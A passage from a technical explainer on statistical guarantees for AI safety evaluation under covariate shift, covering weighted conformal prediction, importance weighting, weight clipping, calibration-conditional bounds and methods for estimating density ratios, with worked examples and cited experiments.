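The proof gives a minimum for coverage but no useful maximum. Without weights, coverage can exceed the target by at most 1/(n + 1) if there are no ties. With weights, a single example can have a large share of the total weight, so coverage can be far above the target. *Finite-Sample Optimal Conformal Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift* (Li, 2026) avoids this by choosing the threshold partly at random, which makes coverage exactly 1 − α. For the new input of weight 10 in the table, Li's rule would return every answer only 24% of the time and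 would otherwise use a finite threshold, most often 0.9. But two users who send the same input can get different sets of answers.

### When the threshold is infinite

The threshold is infinite whenever the new input's share of the mass is more than α, which happens when

w(x) > α/(1 − α) × Σ_j w(x_j)

Suppose there are 1,000 calibration examples and their ratios average 1. With an allowed failure rate of 10%, the limit is 0.111 × 1,000, or about 111. Any input more than 111 times as common in deployment as in testing gets the full set of possible answers, so the user learns nothing from it.

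With an allowed rate of 0.1%, the limit falls to 1.001, so almost any input that is more common in deployment than in testing gets the full set. Low failure rates therefore require many calibration examples under a shift. An input with ratio w needs about w/α of them to get a finite threshold. In the running example, type A prompts have a ratio of 21, so they would need about 21,000 examples. With only 10,000, the limit is about 10, and every type A prompt gets the full set.

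The remaining 99% of prompts are affected too, because each type A prompt in the calibration set has 0.21% of the mass, more than the allowed 0.1%. The threshold for other prompts therefore can't be lower than the highest type A score, so one unusual calibration example can make the sets much larger for nearly all users.

The guarantee still holds, because a set with every possible answer is never wrong. *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026), a paper on models that predict the effects of actions, notes that large weights can push the threshold to infinity without changing the coverage guarantee. A developer who reports coverage should therefore also report how many deployment inputs get the full set. If the threshold controls how cautious a system is, an infinite threshold means the most cautious setting, such as refusing to answer. That setting may be sensible for an input that testing hardly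 covered, but a system that uses it often isn't very useful.

### The link with importance weighting

Suppose a failure is any score above a threshold t. The self-normalised estimate of the deployment failure rate is then

Σ w_i · 1{s_i > t} / Σ w_i

where 1{s_i > t} is 1 if the score is above t and 0 otherwise. Importance weighting fixes t and calculates this rate. Weighted conformal prediction fixes the rate and looks for t, using the same weighted distribution of scores. With the weights in the table, the estimated deployment failure rate at a threshold of 0.7 is 5/9, or 56%, compared with 20% unweighted. The lowest threshold with an estimated rate of 40% or less is 0.9.

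The only difference is the point at infinity. Weighted conformal prediction counts the new input as a failure with its own weight, and requires

(Σ w_i · 1{s_i > t} + w(x)) / (Σ w_i + w(x)) ≤ α

For a new input of weight 10, the left-hand side is at least 10/19, or 53%, no matter how high the threshold is. *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026) explains that weighting also extends the risk-control guarantee to other measures of harm when the density ratio is known.

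Leaving out the extra term gives one threshold for every input, and the system doesn't need to know the ratio for each new one. Pournaderi describes this as the natural choice in practice, but it gives up the exact guarantee. The later paper by Pournaderi proves that the effect on coverage becomes negligible in large samples if the chi-squared divergence is finite. How large the sample has to be depends on the allowed failure rate. In the running example with 10,000 calibration prompts, the extra term adds about 0.21 percentage points for a type A prompt, which is small compared with an allowed rate of 10% but about twice an allowed rate of 0.1%.

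The extra term is most useful when the calibration set is missing a type of input. If a set of 1,000 prompts happens to contain no type A prompts, the importance-weighted estimate doesn't show that they're missing. With an allowed rate of 1%, weighted conformal prediction would still return the full set for every type A prompt, because their ratio of 21 is above the limit of 10. This protection depends on knowing the ratio, which is hard to estimate for a type of input missing from the calibration set.

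An evaluator can also use the whole weighted distribution instead of a single threshold. Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift*, use it to assign a probability to every range of outcomes, such as the chance that a measurement will exceed a safety limit. They conjectured that these probabilities are correctly calibrated under covariate shift, and their simulations supported this. Li has since proved that randomised coverage is exact at every level, which implies the conjecture for the split version of their method.

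### The aircraft wing experiment

Tibshirani and colleagues also tried the weighted method on the wing-noise data, with about 375 calibration records in each random split. They had created the shift, so they knew the true density ratio, which was proportional to exp(x₅ − x₁), where x₁ is the log of the sound frequency and x₅ is the log of a thickness measurement.

They then repeated the test with estimated ratios. They trained logistic regression and random forest classifiers to tell the calibration inputs from the shifted ones, and converted the predicted probabilities into ratios.

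| Intervals | Inputs | Average coverage (target 90%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | No shift | 90.2% |
| Unweighted | Shifted | 82.2% |
| Weighted, true ratios | Shifted | 90.8% |
| Weighted, logistic regression | Shifted | 91.0% |
| Weighted, random forests | Shifted | 91.0% |

Weighting brought average coverage back to the target, but coverage varied more from split to split than it did for the unweighted method without a shift. To find out why, the researchers ran the unweighted method on unshifted data with the number of calibration points reduced to the effective sample size. Coverage then varied by almost the same amount as it had with weighting, so they concluded that the smaller effective sample size fully explained the extra variation.

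Effective sample size doesn't accurately predict the variance of coverage for every shift. Pournaderi compares three shifts with the same effective sample size and a 90% target. The variance matches the prediction when the ratio is unrelated to the score. It is about 19% higher than predicted when the large ratios fall on high scores, and about 45% lower when they fall on low scores. Safety evaluators should probably expect the higher variance, since systems often do badly on the inputs that testing under-represents.

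Coverage varied only slightly more with estimated ratios than with the true ones, but the test was easy because there were only five input variables and the true ratio had exactly the form that logistic regression assumes. The random forests were less reliable. In about 2% of cases they gave a probability of 1 that an input came from the shifted set, which implies an infinite ratio, so the researchers limited the predicted probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99. Even then, some intervals were much longer than those from logistic regression.

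Weighting also doesn't improve the underlying model. The weighted intervals were longer than ordinary intervals with the same effective sample size, because the researchers had fitted the regression to unshifted data and left it unchanged.

### What the guarantee averages over

The probability in the guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets, new inputs and outcomes, so the guarantee does not bound the failure rate for any particular input or type of input.

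In the running example, type A prompts make up 1.05% of deployment. If the allowed failure rate is 5%, the system could fail on every type A prompt and still meet the guarantee, as long as it failed on less than 4% of the others. Weighting makes the calibration set reflect how common type A prompts are in deployment, but it doesn't separately limit the failure rate on those prompts.

A guarantee that held for each input separately would be much stronger. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out in their textbook that it would also hold under every covariate shift, without density ratios. But Tibshirani and colleagues cite proofs that, when inputs vary continuously, any method with this guarantee for all data distributions must give intervals of infinite average length.

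If an evaluator can identify a group of inputs in advance, calibrating on that group alone can give a guarantee for it. This needs no weights if the group's composition is the same in testing and deployment, but each group needs enough examples of its own. An allowed failure rate of 5% for type A requires at least 19 type A prompts, which would take about 38,000 random draws from P to collect. A rate of 0.1% requires 999, or about two million draws. As with importance weighting, adding type A prompts directly would take far fewer prompts.

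The guarantee doesn't apply to a single calibration set either, although a developer normally has only one. Pournaderi notes that even without a shift, the threshold from a large calibration set gives a failure rate above the allowed level about half the time. Weighting usually makes the rate vary more between calibration sets.

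## What do extreme density ratios do to estimates and guarantees?

Both corrections give the most weight to inputs with large density ratios, the inputs that testing covers least well. The largest ratio in the running example is 21, but ratios can also reach 100,000 or have no upper limit. Large ratios make estimates noisy and make the failure rate from a single calibration set hard to predict. The usual remedy, clipping, adds a bias that is often too large to accept when failures are rare.

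### Infinite variance

Suppose each input is a number between 0 and 1, all values are equally likely in testing, and the density ratio is w(x) = 1/(2√x). The average of w over P is 1, as it must be for any density ratio. The average of w² is the integral of 1/(4x) from 0 to 1, which is infinite because 1/(4x) grows so quickly near zero. Inputs below 0.0001 make up 0.01% of test inputs but 1% of deployment inputs, and their ratios are all at least 50.

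The density ratio here has infinite variance, so if the system fails about equally often on all inputs, the plain importance-weighted estimate does too. The estimate still approaches the true failure rate as the number of tests grows, because that requires only a finite mean. The formula n/(1 + χ²) gives an effective sample size of zero for any n, but the version calculated from a sample gives an ordinary-looking number. By my calculation, that number is typically about 36% of n for 10,000 tests and 26% for a million, and the percentage keeps falling as n grows.

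Although the variance is infinite in this example, the typical error shrinks only slightly more slowly than 1/√n. With steeper ratios, it shrinks much more slowly. If w(x) = 0.1/x^0.9, the mean is still 1, but the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^0.1, so halving it takes about 1,000 times as many tests.

### How many tests are enough?

Since an estimate can have infinite variance and still be usable, Chatterjee and Diaconis based their sample-size rule on a different quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the average logarithm of the density ratio over deployment inputs:

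D = E_Q[ln w]

Chatterjee and Diaconis proved that if the log density ratio ln w is close to D for most deployment inputs, importance sampling needs roughly e^D samples for an accurate estimate, and a sample much larger than this is enough. Intuitively, a typical deployment input has a ratio of about e^D, so inputs like it are about e^D times rarer in testing, and a much smaller test set would probably contain none.

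For w = 1/(2√x), D is 1 − ln 2, or 0.31, and e^D is only 1.4. By this measure the shift is mild.

Many small shifts can add up to a severe one. Suppose each input consists of 100 independent measurements, each with a standard normal distribution in testing and a mean half a standard deviation higher in deployment. Each measurement contributes 0.125 to D, so D is 12.5 and e^D is about 270,000. The mean squared ratio is e^25, or about 72 billion, so under the effective sample size formula, 72 billion tests are equivalent to one test from deployment. That is far too pessimistic for most purposes, because the mean squared ratio comes mostly from inputs with enormous ratios, which are very rare even in deployment. The figure of 270,000 is also rough, because ln w has a standard deviation of 5 over deployment inputs, and adding 5 to ln w multiplies the ratio by about 150.

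The rule is much less useful for rare failures. In the running example D is 0.022 and e^D is 1.02, so under the rule a handful of tests should be enough. That may be enough to estimate a quantity spread evenly over deployment prompts, but almost all the failures are on type A prompts, and it takes 10,000 tests on average to see one type A failure. The error bound in Chatterjee and Diaconis's theorem is proportional to the square root of the failure rate. For a rate of 0.22% the square root is 4.7%, about 21 times the rate, so an error that is small relative to the square root can still be much larger than the rate.

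### Runs with many steps

For an agent that browses the web or writes software, one test is a whole run, and the input is everything that users, web pages and tools supply during the run. The density ratio of a run is the product of the ratios at each step. The probabilities of the agent's actions cancel, because the same agent with the same history is equally likely to take each action in testing and in deployment.

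Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*, work out what this does to the variance. If the steps are independent and equally shifted, the mean squared ratio after T steps is

(1 + χ²)^T

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of one step. A divergence of 0.1 per step, half that of the running example, becomes a factor of 1.1^50, or about 117, after 50 steps. Ten thousand test runs then have an effective sample size of about 85. After 100 steps the factor is nearly 14,000, and the effective sample size is below one.

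The Kullback–Leibler rule gives lower numbers, but they also grow exponentially with the number of steps. For small shifts, the divergence D is about half of χ², so D grows by roughly 0.05 per step. This makes e^D about 12 after 50 steps, 150 after 100 and 22,000 after 200.

The steps of a real run are not independent, and a few may account for most of the shift. Chen and colleagues note that the growth is still exponential for many processes in which each step depends on the one before, at a rate that depends on the process. One way to avoid this growth is to compare the long-term frequency of each situation instead of the probability of whole runs, because the ratio of these frequencies doesn't grow with the length of the run. This ratio is enough to estimate the number of failures per step, but not the rate of failures that depend on the whole sequence, such as a series of individually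 harmless steps that together cause harm.

### Checking for heavy tails

Aki Vehtari and colleagues developed a popular check for extreme weights. It fits a Pareto distribution, a standard model of heavy tails, to the largest weights and reports a shape parameter, k. The weights have finite variance if k is below 0.5 and a finite mean if k is below 1. The usual advice is to distrust the weighted estimate if the fitted k is above about 0.7. The true k is 0.5 for the ratio 1/(2√x) and 0.9 for the steeper ratio 0.1/x^0.9.

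A high k is a good reason to distrust an estimate, but a low k is only weak evidence that the estimate is reliable, because the check uses only the weights in the sample. The running example has only two different ratios, so there is no tail to fit. Like the effective sample size, the check does not detect when a test set has no type A prompts, and it does not account for where the system fails. Applying it to the weighted failures would account for this in principle, but 10,000 tests produce only about two failures.

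### Clipping the ratios

Clipping replaces every ratio above a chosen limit B with B. The variance of the plain estimate is then at most Bθ/n, where θ is the deployment failure rate, even if it was infinite before clipping.

The cost is that the estimate is too low on average. Each input with a ratio above B loses (w − B) times its chance of failure. That chance is at most 1, so the bias can't exceed

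Δ_B = E_P[max(w − B, 0)]

This bound also equals 1 minus the average clipped ratio over P, so an evaluator who knows the ratios can estimate it without any outcomes. For w = 1/(2√x), the bound is exactly 1/(4B) when B is at least 1. Clipping at B = 25 is therefore worthwhile for a system that fails 10% of the time, because it limits the bias to 1 percentage point and reduces the mean squared ratio from infinity to about 2.2.

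Clipping is a poor choice in the running example. Clipping at 10 reduces the ratio for type A prompts from 20.99 to 10, and the expected estimate falls from 0.22% to 0.11%. The standard error also falls by about half, from 0.21 to 0.10 percentage points, so it is about as large relative to the estimate as before. The result still depends on one or two type A failures, each with a smaller weight.

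Correcting for the bias doesn't help either. The largest possible bias is 0.05% × (20.99 − 10), or 0.55%, and adding it to the expected estimate gives 0.66%, three times the true failure rate. The correction is so large because it allows for the system failing on every type A prompt, when it actually fails on one in five.

### Clipping in weighted conformal prediction

An extreme ratio can also ruin a conformal threshold. The numbers below fit an example in *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (Wang and Goel, 2026). Suppose the target coverage is 90% and there are 10,000 calibration examples. One kind of input makes up a millionth of the test distribution but 10% of deployment, and its nonconformity scores are lower than those of all other inputs.

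About 1% of calibration sets contain an example of this kind. Its ratio is about 100,000, which gives it 92% of the total weight, so the threshold drops to its score or below. The system then covers at most the 10% of deployment inputs that are of this kind and fails on the other 90%. In the remaining 99% of calibration sets, coverage is about 91%. Coverage averaged over all calibration sets is therefore still slightly above 90%, so the guarantee of weighted conformal prediction holds, even though a developer with one of the bad sets has a system that fails on most deployment inputs.

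Wang and Goel's remedy has three steps:

1. Estimate the density ratio by choosing the best fit among candidates that are already clipped at B. Clipping after the fit, as Tibshirani and colleagues did, leaves the fit itself exposed to extreme values.
2. Estimate Δ_B as 1 minus the average fitted ratio over a fresh sample of test inputs.
3. Run weighted conformal prediction with the clipped ratios, raising the target coverage by the estimated Δ_B plus a small margin.

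They prove that, for all but a fraction δ of calibration sets, coverage is then between 1 − α and 1 − α + 2Δ_B + 12ε, where ε is a chosen error tolerance. The upper limit rules out meeting the target by returning every answer. The theorem assumes that the true ratio is among the candidates before clipping and that the scores vary continuously. The required calibration set size grows in proportion to B²/ε² but doesn't depend on the variance of the true ratio.

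The theorem is more useful for showing how the required sample size grows than for choosing an actual sample size. With B = 10, ε = 1% and 95% confidence, the constants in the proof require about 140 million labelled calibration examples.

The correction also has to be smaller than the allowed failure rate. In the example with the one-in-a-million input, clipping at 10 gives a Δ_B of almost exactly 10%. Adding this to the 90% target raises the target to 100%, so the system has to return every answer. Heavy clipping is useful only when inputs with extreme ratios make up a smaller share of deployment than the allowed failure rate.

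Wang and Goel tested weighted conformal prediction, with and without clipping, on iWildCam, a set of 203,029 wildlife camera photographs showing 182 species. The calibration and deployment photographs came from different camera locations, and each of the 30 trials used a new sample of locations. The target coverage was 80%. Ordinary conformal prediction fell well short on average. Weighted conformal prediction came close to 80% on average both with and without clipping, and coverage varied least between trials with clipping. However, with higher clipping limits of 40 and 80, coverage fell well below the target. A simple trade-off between bias and variance can't easily explain this, because the unclipped version reached the target on average, but 30 trials may be too few to settle the question.

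In another test, they predicted crime rates in 1,994 US communities after splitting them by racial composition. On one of the four splits, the methods with low clipping limits greatly undercovered, and only the methods with high limits or no clipping avoided this. The researchers suggest that none of their candidate ratios fitted that shift well, in which case the theorem doesn't apply.

### A guarantee for most calibration sets

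The one-in-a-million example shows why a developer might want a stronger promise than average coverage. A calibration-conditional guarantee, also called a PAC guarantee (for "probably approximately correct"), has two parameters, the allowed failure rate α and the fraction δ of calibration sets for which the promise may fail:

Pr(failure rate under Q ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ

The outer probability is over calibration sets. When there is no shift, the developer can get this guarantee from the binomial distribution. With 10,000 calibration examples and α and δ both 5%, the threshold can leave at most about 460 calibration failures, instead of 500, to allow for a calibration set that happens to be unusually easy.

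When the inputs shift, the crudest method is to calibrate on unweighted test data with an allowed rate of α/B, where B is again the largest density ratio. This method relies on the same bound as the B × 3/n rule. In the running example, the allowed rate is 5%/21, or 0.24%, which usually makes the system far more cautious than it needs to be.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift*, use rejection sampling instead. They keep each calibration example with probability w/B, where w is the example's density ratio and B is the largest ratio. An example with half the largest ratio is therefore kept half the time. The kept examples have the same distribution as deployment inputs, so the binomial method works on them without weights.

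However, only about n/B examples survive. In the running example, 10,000 calibration prompts shrink to about 476, nearly all of them ordinary prompts that each had a 4.7% chance of surviving. The threshold may leave only 15 failures among these 476, or 3.2%, compared with 4.6% when there is no shift.

Park and colleagues compared these methods on an image classifier with 345 categories. They calibrated it on a mixture of image styles and deployed it on sketches only. They allowed a failure rate of 10% and used estimated density ratios. Weighted conformal prediction failed 11.6% of the time on average. Rejection sampling failed 9.7% of the time and returned 28 categories per image. The α/B method failed 2% of the time but returned 142 categories per image.

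Rejection sampling is also random, so two developers with the same data can get different thresholds. Pournaderi reran it 300 times on one calibration set of 5,000 data points from the running example. Coverage ranged from 93.3% to 98.8%, with a target of 95%. Discarding data points at random caused about as much variation as drawing a new calibration set.

*High Probability Risk Control Under Covariate Shift* (Almeida, Bravo and colleagues, 2025) keeps every calibration example. Its method lists the possible thresholds in advance, from most to least cautious, and for each in turn tests the hypothesis that the deployment failure rate is above α. Each test uses the weighted failures, w_i Z_i, whose average over P is the deployment failure rate. The method stops at the first threshold for which it can't reject the hypothesis and uses the one before it. It needs no correction for running many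 tests, because it can approve an unsafe threshold only if it wrongly approves the first unsafe one on the list, and the chance of that is at most δ.

The preferred method for the individual tests is the betting method of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, which adapts to the variance of the data. The approach also works for harms other than a wrong prediction set, and it can control several at once. In experiments on simulated fraud detection and image classification, it was consistently less conservative than rejection sampling. But a weighted failure can take any value between 0 and B, so extreme density ratios still make the tests less sensitive.

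### The worst slice of deployment

Pournaderi's method uses the standard weighted threshold, without the point at infinity, and raises the target coverage from 1 − α to 1 − α + γ. The problem is to find a margin γ large enough to give the guarantee.

Let q be the threshold at which the deployment failure rate would be exactly α. If the system fails more often than α, its threshold must be below q. The weighted share of calibration scores below q must then be at least 1 − α + γ, because the chosen threshold already reaches that level. But the true share below q is only 1 − α. The failure rate can therefore exceed α only if the weighted share below q exceeds its expected value by at least γ. Standard inequalities limit how often that can happen, and because q is fixed, they don't have to cover every possible threshold at once.

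The size of the margin depends mainly on the variance of the terms in that average. For continuous scores, it is approximately

α² · E_P[w²] + (1 − 2α) · E_Q[w · 1{s > q}]

The first part depends on the chi-squared divergence. The second adds up the ratios of the deployment inputs on which the system fails. These inputs make up a fraction α of deployment, but nobody knows in advance which they are. In the worst case, they are the inputs with the largest ratios, so the second part is at most (1 − 2α) · α times the average ratio over those inputs.

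In the running example with an allowed failure rate of 5%, the worst slice contains all the type A prompts, which are 1.05% of deployment and have a ratio of 21. The rest of the slice, 3.95% of deployment, consists of ordinary prompts with a ratio of 0.99. The average ratio over the slice is 5.2, so the variance is about a quarter of what a bound based on the maximum of 21 would give. With 10,000 calibration examples and δ = 5%, the margin is 1.2 percentage points. The threshold can then leave a weighted calibration failure rate of 3.8%, compared with 3.2% for rejection sampling.

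This advantage disappears as the allowed failure rate falls, because the worst slice shrinks until it contains only type A prompts.

| Allowed failure rate | Average ratio over the worst slice |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3.1 |
| 5% | 5.2 |
| 2% | 11.5 |
| 1% | 21.0 |
| 0.1% | 21.0 |

Pournaderi also proves a limit on what any method can achieve. For any covariate shift, any rule that sets one threshold for all inputs, and a large enough calibration set, there is some pattern of scores for which the failure rate misses α by at least

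(1/(4√2)) · √((1 + χ²) · α(1 − α)/n)

with a probability of at least 25%. No such rule can therefore escape the cost of the chi-squared divergence. In the running example this minimum is only 0.04 percentage points, about a thirtieth of the margin of 1.2 points. It is still unknown whether a better method could avoid paying for the worst slice.

### How the methods compare

Pournaderi compared the methods in simulations that used the running example's density ratios, an allowed failure rate of 5% and δ = 5%. The table shows how much wider each method's median prediction interval was than the median interval from the same weighted threshold without a safety margin.

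| Extra width, by number of calibration examples | 2,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted threshold with a margin | 19.2% | 10.4% | 4.8% |
| The same, with clipped ratios | 13.5% | 9.5% | 4.8% |
| Rejection sampling | 36.8% | 18.4% | 7.8% |
| Rejection sampling with clipped ratios | 11.8% | 9.3% | 7.6% |
| Weighted learn-then-test, without betting | 56.6% | 27.0% | 11.0% |
| No weights, allowed rate of 4% | 11.7% | 9.2% | 7.2% |
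| No weights, allowed rate of α/B | 99.1% | 88.3% | 81.8% |

All of these methods met the guarantee, within simulation error. The weighted threshold without a margin didn't.

The method with an allowed rate of 4% ignores the density ratios. It works because P and Q differ on only 1% of their probability, so their failure rates can differ by at most 1 percentage point. With 5,000 examples or fewer, it did as well as any other method in the table. With 20,000, the weighted threshold was clearly better, because its margin shrinks with more data while the 1-point allowance stays fixed.

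Pournaderi's comparison didn't include the betting version of learn-then-test that Almeida and colleagues recommend. On four real datasets with larger artificial shifts, clipped rejection sampling gave the narrowest intervals, 2 to 24 percentage points narrower than the clipped weighted threshold. In those datasets, the average ratio over the worst slice was at least about half the maximum, so using that average instead of the maximum helped less.

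The simulations in the table also assume that the developer knows the mean squared ratio and the average over the worst slice exactly. Both are averages over the distribution of inputs, so knowing the ratio for each input isn't enough to calculate them. When Pournaderi estimated them from 10,000 unlabelled test inputs, the extra width with 5,000 calibration examples rose from about 10% to 29%, compared with 19% for rejection sampling. The final estimates used half of the unlabelled inputs, which contained only 2.5 type A prompts on average. With a million unlabelled inputs, the extra width was 12%.

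### Low failure rates

An allowed failure rate of 5% is far too high for most safety purposes, and the ranking changes at lower rates. Suppose a developer in the running example wants 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%. Rejection sampling needs about 3,000 surviving examples without a failure, which takes about 63,000 calibration examples. Learn-then-test needs at least as many, since no method that uses only the value of B can need fewer when no failures are observed. By my calculation, the simplest version of Pournaderi's margin needs about 126,000 calibration examples before it gives a finite threshold.

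Clipping hardly helps when the target is 0.1%, because limiting the weights to 19 can already introduce a bias of 0.1%. The unweighted method is no use either, because its allowance of 1 percentage point is ten times the target.

Changing the test mix works much better. With the 500 extra type A prompts from the earlier example, the largest ratio is 1.04, so rejection sampling would keep about 10,100 of the 10,500 examples, more than three times as many as needed.

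## How are density ratios estimated, and where do the estimates go wrong?

The calculations so far mostly assumed that the evaluator knows the density ratio w(x). In practice, the evaluator has to estimate it from a sample of test inputs and a sample of ungraded deployment inputs.

Most methods estimate the density ratio directly. Another approach is to estimate the two densities separately and divide, but where the denominator p(x) is close to zero, a small error in it causes a large error in the ratio.

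### Turning a classifier into a density ratio

The most common method is to train a classifier to tell deployment inputs from test inputs. Let c(x) be the probability it gives that input x came from deployment, and let n_P and n_Q be the sizes of the two samples. Training minimises the average logistic loss over both samples combined, where the loss is −ln c(x) for a deployment input and −ln(1 − c(x)) for a test input.

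Inputs like x appear in the deployment sample in proportion to n_Q · q(x) and in the test sample in proportion to n_P · p(x). The best possible classifier therefore has odds of

c(x)/(1 − c(x)) = n_Q · q(x) / (n_P · p(x))

and rearranging gives the density ratio:

w(x) = (n_P/n_Q) × c(x)/(1 − c(x))

In the running example, suppose 5 of 10,000 test prompts and 525 of 50,000 deployment prompts are type A. A perfect classifier gives a type A prompt a probability of 525/530, or 99.1%, of coming from deployment. The odds are 105, and multiplying them by 10,000/50,000 gives the correct ratio of 21. Without that factor, every ratio and the plain importance-weighted estimate would be five times too large, but the self-normalised estimate and weighted conformal prediction would not change.

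### Fitting the ratio directly

Least-squares importance fitting, from Kanamori, Hido and Sugiyama (2009), in *A Least-squares Approach to Direct Importance Estimation*, looks for the function ŵ with the smallest mean squared error, E_P[(ŵ − w)²]. The true w is unknown, but E_P[ŵ · w] equals E_Q[ŵ], so expanding the square gives

E_P[ŵ²] − 2E_Q[ŵ] + a constant

The evaluator can estimate both averages from the samples. If ŵ is a weighted sum of fixed functions of the input, the evaluator can find the best coefficients quickly by solving a set of linear equations.

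*Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation* (Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues, 2008) presents the Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure (KLIEP), which makes the reweighted test distribution, ŵ · p, as close as possible to q in Kullback–Leibler divergence. It does this by maximising E_Q[ln ŵ] while keeping the average of ŵ over P at 1. Without that constraint, making every ratio larger would always increase E_Q[ln ŵ]. *Density Ratio Estimation with Stein Displacement Fields* (2026) describes a version in which ln ŵ is a linear function of the input's features plus a constant that keeps the average at 1.

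Kernel mean matching chooses weights that make the average features of the test inputs match those of the deployment inputs. Kimura and Hino warn that matching a finite number of averages may not give the true ratio even with unlimited data. Kernel mean matching therefore uses a kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two inputs. It minimises

‖E_P[ŵ(x) · k(x, ·)] − E_Q[k(x, ·)]‖²

where k is the kernel. With a Gaussian kernel, this amounts to matching infinitely many features at once. In its usual form, the method gives weights only for the test inputs in the sample. That is enough for importance weighting, but weighted conformal prediction also needs the ratio for each new input.

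Sugiyama, Suzuki and Kanamori showed that logistic regression and the other three methods are special cases of one framework. The methods all estimate the same density ratio but differ in how heavily they penalise different errors.

### Why high dimension is hard

As the earlier example with 100 measurements showed, small shifts in many features can add up to extreme ratios. To get a general formula, suppose the inputs have a normal distribution in both testing and deployment, with the same spread, and the means differ by d standard deviations in total. Over test inputs, ln w then has a normal distribution with mean −d²/2 and variance d². The standard formula for the average of an exponential gives

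E_P[w²] = exp(2 × (−d²/2) + 4d²/2) = e^(d²)

Language-model prompts are usually compared through embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's content. If an embedding has 384 independent dimensions, and the mean of each differs by 0.2 standard deviations between testing and deployment, then d² is 384 × 0.04, or 15.36, and the mean squared ratio is about 4.7 million. Even the less pessimistic Kullback–Leibler rule requires about 2,200 tests.

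This shift is barely detectable in any single dimension. The best classifier using one dimension is right 54% of the time, compared with 97.5% for the best classifier using all 384.

Estimation error also adds up across dimensions. Suppose there is no shift, and the evaluator fits an ordinary logistic regression to 1,000 inputs from each distribution. The true coefficients are all zero, but each of the 384 estimates has a sampling variance of about 2/1,000. Together, these errors have the same effect as a shift with d² of about 0.77. The mean squared ratio would be about 2.2 instead of 1, which would cut the effective sample size by more than half.

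### The density chasm

Ratio estimates can also fail when the two samples are too easy to tell apart. In *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation*, Choi, Liao and Ermon (2021) drew samples from two normal distributions with unit variance, centred on (0, 0) and (3, 3). If the first represents test inputs and the second deployment inputs, the true log ratio is 3x₁ + 3x₂ − 9, which is finite for every input, but the classifier's estimates were noticeably wrong.

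Choi and colleagues explain this with a simpler, one-dimensional case. In our terms, test inputs have mean −m, deployment inputs have mean m, and the true log ratio is 2m · x, so a logistic regression only has to estimate the slope, 2m. Suppose every test input in the sample is negative and every deployment input is positive. Any positive slope then classifies them all correctly, and a steeper slope always reduces the loss by making the correct predictions more confident. The fitted slope therefore grows without limit, and so do the classifier's odds.

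Avoiding this requires overlapping samples, and the sample size needed for overlap grows exponentially with m². About one test input in 740 is positive when m is 3, and one in 3.5 million when m is 5.

In practice, training stops before the slope becomes infinite, so the fitted ratios depend on when training stopped. Nearly all test inputs get ratios close to zero, so the plain importance-weighted estimate is also close to zero, even if the system failed often. The self-normalised estimate depends on the few test inputs that look most like deployment inputs. Checking whether the ratios average 1 over test inputs would reveal the problem, unless the evaluator has already rescaled them to average 1.

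Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020) named this problem the density chasm in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*. They found that it usually appears when the Kullback–Leibler divergence is above about 20 nats (units of natural logarithm). In one of their examples, the classifier had the right form and only one unknown parameter, which they estimated by grid search. The estimate was still far off with 10,000 samples from each distribution, so limited data alone was enough to cause the failure. Increasing the sample size exponentially reduced the error only linearly.

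### Attempts to bridge the chasm

Rhodes and colleagues create a series of intermediate datasets between the two samples, for example by mixing pairs of inputs in gradually changing proportions. Neighbouring datasets are similar enough for a classifier to estimate the density ratio between them well, so the researchers train a classifier on each neighbouring pair and multiply the resulting ratios.

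However, each classifier trains only on its own pair of datasets, while the final estimate multiplies the ratios from all of them at the same input. Srivastava, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy*, showed that a classifier can be accurate on its own pair and wrong on the original test and deployment inputs. They instead train a single classifier to distinguish test inputs, deployment inputs and one or more auxiliary datasets that overlap with both. Its deployment score minus its test score estimates the log density ratio, and the auxiliary data provide training examples in the gap between test and deployment inputs.

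Choi and colleagues use an invertible neural network to map both samples into a shared space before comparing them. The mapping leaves the density ratio unchanged, but Srivastava and colleagues object that this also means it can't reduce the overall difference between the distributions.

The table shows their estimates of the average log ratio for pairs of normal distributions.

| Average log ratio, in nats | True value | One classifier | Chain of classifiers | Invertible mapping | Auxiliary classes |
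|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 dimension | 200 | 22 | 136 | 15 | 203 |
| 40 dimensions | 20 | 11 | 15 | 15 | 19 |
| 40 dimensions, different means | 100 | 29 | 34 | 14 | 120 |
| 320 dimensions, different means | 240 | 25 | 100 | 11 | 217 |

Auxiliary classes did much better than the other methods, but an error of 20 nats in the log ratio still means the ratio is off by a factor of about 485 million. Srivastava and colleagues give no error bounds and say the choice of auxiliary data strongly affects the results.

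Newer methods follow a continuous path between distributions. In *Flow-Based Density Ratio Estimation for Intractable Distributions with Applications in Genomics*, Antipov, Palma and colleagues (2026) train a model that gradually turns noise into data from either distribution, and track the log ratio along a single path from an input back to noise. With 100,000 samples from each distribution, their estimates of an average log ratio were off by at most 0.16 nats in 20 to 160 dimensions. An ordinary classifier was off by 10 nats in 40 dimensions and 20 in 80. In 320 dimensions, two of the three versions of the new method were off by about 21 nats and the third by 1.2. The method assumes that the two distributions cover the same inputs.

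The best path varies from problem to problem. In a test reported in *A Minimum Variance Path Principle* (2026), one standard path had a mean squared error of 0.4 at one end of a range of settings, and another had 10.4. At the other end, the first path's error was 0.31 and the second's was 0.07. The researchers could compare paths because they knew the true ratios, which an evaluator doesn't know.

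In *Estimating Implicit Expected Log Density Ratios*, Amalanshu, Squires and colleagues (2026) prove that some uncertainty remains even when the density ratios are known exactly. They study the log ratio between two known distributions, averaged over inputs from a third, unknown distribution. Any valid confidence interval for this average has a minimum width that grows with the divergence between the two known distributions. Intermediate distributions may help during training, but they don't remove this minimum. The minimum is a weak bound, and intervals in practice may be much wider.

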